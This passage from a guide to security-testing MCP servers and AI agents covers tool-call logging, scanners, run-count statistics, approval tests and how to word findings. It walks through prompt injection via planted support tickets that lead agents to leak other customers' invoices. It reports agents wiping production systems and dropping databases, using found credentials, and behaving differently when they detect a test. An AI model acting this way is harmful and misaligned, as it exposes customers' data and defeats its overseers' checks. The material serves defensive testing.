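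An agent's description of its own actions can't replace these logs. *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, makes this point about PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for automated attacks on AI systems. If an agent replies that it will disable a firewall, PyRIT can score the reply but doesn't check whether the agent called the firewall. The alliance advises connecting the agent to a system that records its tool calls and comparing those records with its replies.

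OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, recommends keeping detailed records of tool calls that nobody can alter, but it also warns that attackers can retrieve tokens from protocol logs. The tester can address both concerns by logging an identifier for each credential instead of the credential itself, and by storing the logs where the agent can't read or change them.

### Direct calls for servers, repeated runs for agents

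A fault in a server's code usually produces the same result each time, so a script can test for it without a model. One wrongly answered call proves the fault, so the tester doesn't need to estimate how often it happens.

Several programs can do part of this work. The free web scanner ZAP (2026) can list everything an MCP server exposes, send a representative request to each item, and then scan and fuzz the server (send it many malformed inputs). ZAP described this feature in May 2026, before the protocol's July revision, so a tester should confirm that it supports the server's protocol version. PortSwigger's *MCP Server Scanner*, an extension for Burp Suite, also checks for ways to bypass sign-in, hidden methods and weak token validation.

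Padilla's program, Corvus, has 34 test modules, of which 21 send requests to running servers. Padilla used it to find 68 reportable vulnerabilities in 414 live servers. But Padilla assumed an attacker without an account, so the scan couldn't show whether one signed-in user would receive another's data. General-purpose scanners have a similar limit, because a server's replies don't show that a support worker shouldn't see invoices, but the permission table does.

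Canaries also give stronger evidence than some automated scans. Padilla inferred from a response time of 11.9 seconds, instead of the usual 0.3, that one server could be made to contact a cloud provider's internal address. A slow response can have other causes, whereas a canary in the response shows which record came back.

Concurrency faults are the exception, because finding them takes many overlapping calls from several accounts.

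Agents need repeated runs because the same request can lead a model to choose different tools or arguments each time. In *MCP in Burp Suite*, the security company TrustedSec says it regularly tested MCP integrations through a language model. Such tests miss any server fault that the model never triggers.

If an agent run leaks data, the tester can replay the logged calls with a script and the same credential to see whether the failure is in enforcement or in the flow. This is easier if the tester has already tested the server separately and knows which calls it refuses.

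Before relying on a clean result, the tester should run the scripts against a server with known faults. This can be otto-support, a deliberately vulnerable MCP server that Bishop Fox built as a hacking exercise, or a copy of the tester's own server with one check removed.

### How many runs to make

If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, an agent that leaks data in 10% of runs has a 90% chance of passing a single run. Its chance of passing 29 in a row is 0.9^29, or about 5%, so 29 runs have about a 95% chance of revealing the problem.

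If a test runs *n* times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This comes from setting the chance of *n* clean runs, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% and solving for *p*. The bound is about 5% after 59 clean runs and about 1% after 299.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 10% failure | Chance of seeing a 1% failure | Upper bound if all runs are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
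| 1 | 10% | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| 29 | 95% | 25% | 10% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 45% | 5% |
| 299 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 1% |

If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, a test series of that length with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower.

The same arithmetic applies after a fix. Suppose an agent leaked data in 10% of runs, the developer changes its instructions, and ten new runs leak nothing. That would happen about 35% of the time even if the change had no effect.

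A run counts towards *n* only if the agent reached the point where it could have failed. If the agent crashed before reading the planted ticket, the run doesn't show whether it resists injection. The tester should also record whether the agent finished its ordinary job, as AgentDojo does, because otherwise an agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* describes AgentDojo as a set of 97 tasks and 629 security test cases from ETH Zurich that measures both usefulness and resistance to attack.

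Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and have the same failure rate. Each run should therefore start with a new conversation, restored data and no memory of earlier runs. Even then, the assumption may not hold across different attacks. In the Anthropic tests of GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in the GitHub case, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time. The measured figure was 20%, probably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others and the successes were concentrated in those scenarios.

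For this reason, 299 runs with one planted ticket provide strong evidence about that ticket but little about a differently worded one. The tester should use several wordings and several ordinary jobs, and report results for each wording and job as well as the total.

An average success rate can also understate what a determined attacker can do. Suppose a tester tries ten wordings equally often, and one works half the time while the others never work. The average success rate is 5%, but an attacker who finds the effective wording will succeed half the time. Persistence helps even without a better wording. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who files 100 tickets has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

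Repeated runs help find failures and compare versions, but they can't prove that private data is safe from the next attacker. They are also expensive, since testing four wordings 59 times each takes 236 runs for one user and one job. If the company instead gives the agent a credential that can't open invoices, the tester can check that limit without running the agent, by calling the service directly with that credential and confirming that it refuses. The tester can then save repeated runs for flows that the company can't block this way.

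### Runs without an attacker

Agents can also cause damage when nobody has planted anything. Bishop Fox writes that agents with more tools than their task required have wiped production environments, deleted mailboxes in bulk and dropped customer databases. Canaries alone may not reveal this damage, because a deleted record doesn't turn up anywhere. The tester should copy the test data before each run and compare the copy with the data afterwards.

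Some of these runs should use requests the agent can't complete with its permissions. For example, the support worker might ask whether a customer's refund has gone through, when only the invoice shows this. After the server refuses `read_invoice`, the agent should report that it doesn't have access. The tester can check the log to see whether the agent tried to get the answer another way. The tester can also leave a decoy key in a file the agent will read, to find out whether it would use a credential it came across. The key grants no access, but the tester receives an alert if anyone tries it.

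The decoy and the canaries should have ordinary names, because an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in real use.

Runs without planted text also give a baseline for the injection tests. If the agent opens another customer's invoice in four of 59 ordinary runs and in five of 59 runs with a planted ticket, the tester has little reason to blame the ticket.

### Approval settings

The tester should do one series of runs with the approval settings employees use and another with every call approved automatically. The second series shows how the agent behaves when nobody intervenes. If employees can turn approval off, it also shows what could happen when they do.

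The series with normal settings tests the person as well as the agent. Shen and colleagues list "consent fatigue" among the threats that need enforced policies and guardrails at runtime. A colleague who expects an attack will read every prompt carefully, so the tester should mix the harmful call into a normal day's approvals, with permission from whoever is responsible for the staff involved. The tester should also take a screenshot of each prompt. If a prompt didn't show where the data was going, the client needs a fix even if the colleague refused the call.

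The run-count formulas are less reliable here. If a colleague refuses all ten harmful calls, the formula gives an upper bound of 26% for the rate at which they would approve one. But someone who catches the first harmful call will probably be more careful with the next nine, so the runs aren't independent. Testing several people with one or two harmful calls each gives a more realistic result.

Testers should leave one prompt unanswered to check that the agent doesn't proceed when the prompt times out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) has a "Checker-Out-of-the-Loop" category for failures of human oversight. Its tests include breaching a set limit and measuring how quickly the agent notices and reports that no human is available.

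### When to test again

A clean result applies only to the versions that the tester used. The TypeScript kit's shared-object fault, for instance, returned in a later version of the software after the project had fixed it. The tests to repeat depend on what changed:

| What changed | Direct calls to the server | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| The server or its software kit | All, including calls under load | A short series, or all if the tools or their descriptions changed |
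| The model, its instructions or its filters | None | All |
| The client | Those that test sign-in and tokens | All, including the approval tests |
| The credential or its role | All rows of the table that use it | Those that could reach the affected data |
| A newly connected tool | Rows for that tool | All, because it may offer a new way in or out |

The Cloud Security Alliance suggests running PyRIT automatically when a team updates a model, changes a prompt, releases an application or adjusts a guardrail. A company can also run its own scripts for direct calls at these points, and they are usually quicker and cheaper to run than an agent.

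The vendor of a hosted server may change it without telling customers. A daily script can save the server's list of tools, with their descriptions and arguments, and report any difference from the day before. Any new tool needs rows in the permission table. This comparison won't reveal changes to an existing tool's code, so the direct calls should also run on a schedule.

Runs from different versions can't be pooled. If an old model has 30 clean runs and its replacement has 29, the bound for the new model is about 10% rather than 5%, because only the 29 runs tested it.

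### Assigning responsibility in a finding

A finding should state whether the server, the client, the configuration or the credential must change. The tester reads the log to find the first call that shouldn't have happened or that sent data to the wrong place.

| What must change | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Server | It accepted a call that the caller's rights or its own declared limits ruled out | The support worker gets an invoice by calling `read_invoice` from a script |
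| Client | It skipped an approval that its settings required, or hid what the user was approving | The agent posts a reply without the confirmation that the company had switched on |
| Configuration | A stricter setting would have stopped the call, and nobody had used it | The server has a read-only mode, but it was off |
| Credential | It allows more than anyone using the server needs | The service account can delete invoices, although no tool or job requires it |

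A finding may name more than one of these. In the first example, the server's developer must add a check of the caller's role. The company can also give support workers a separate server whose account has no access to invoices, so that the invoices stay protected if the new check fails.

Token faults can involve a fourth party, the authorization server. Clients name the MCP server they want a token for, but Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that this ties the token to that server only if the authorization server supports the feature. If it doesn't, the MCP server may have no reliable audience value to check. The tester should record what the client requested and what the token contained, because the fix may have to start with the authorization server.

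The model doesn't have its own row because the company usually can't fix it. The finding should still record the model's version, and the tester can report the failure to the model's developer. But changing models doesn't set a fixed limit on what an agent can do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises putting authorization checks in the systems an agent calls rather than relying on the model to decide what is allowed.

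A finding about the finance manager's agent might read: "In 4 of 59 runs with approval off, the agent answered a planted billing ticket with details from another customer's invoice. The manager was entitled to make every call, and the server enforced its limits correctly. We recommend changing the configuration so that the agent drafts replies and the manager posts them." If all 59 runs had been clean, the finding should give that count, the 5% upper bound and the wordings tested, because the runs can't establish that the agent is "not vulnerable."

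### What published guidance covers and omits

PortSwigger's guide is the closest match for the direct calls. It treats an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any program, and it covers hidden tools, session identifiers that servers wrongly accept as proof of identity, sign-in checks that grant access when the check itself fails, and OAuth. It doesn't cover mix-ups between simultaneous callers or agents that obey planted text, and PortSwigger covers attacks on language models in a separate guide. A tester who follows only the MCP guide could therefore pass a server that works correctly and miss that the agent using it leaks data through it.

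OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, still in beta, covers both servers and agents. Its ten risks include permissions that grow over time, prompt injection, weak authorization and missing logs. The project's main page describes the risks briefly and gives no test procedures. The list has no clear category for a server that checks two users' tokens correctly but then sends one user's answer to the other. The closest entry, on shared context, concerns data that passes between users through an agent's working memory.

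According to Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, OWASP's own guide to building secure MCP servers tells developers to isolate users and sessions strictly, and never to accept a session identifier alone as authorization. The permission table helps turn these requirements into tests by listing which records each user should be refused.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guide gives more detail on agents, with twelve categories of tests that include permission escalation, data leaking between sessions, and how far an attacker could get with a compromised agent's credentials. The nonprofit released it on 28 May 2025, two days after Invariant published the GitHub attack, so it predates most of the MCP cases. The guide proposes measuring the percentage of attacks that succeed, and the nonprofit's 2026 article on PyRIT adds that a single refusal doesn't prove an agent is resilient. The article doesn't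 say how many runs would be enough, but the formulas above can be used to calculate that. The article's example prompts come directly from the user, so they don't test whether an agent obeys instructions in a stranger's ticket.

Testers who use these lists to label their findings should name the list as well as the number, because the same number can refer to different problems. "MCP08" means missing logs in OWASP's list and weak authentication in the one Padilla uses. "MCP06" means prompt injection in OWASP's list, while Shen and colleagues use "MCP-06" for failures to keep tenants apart.
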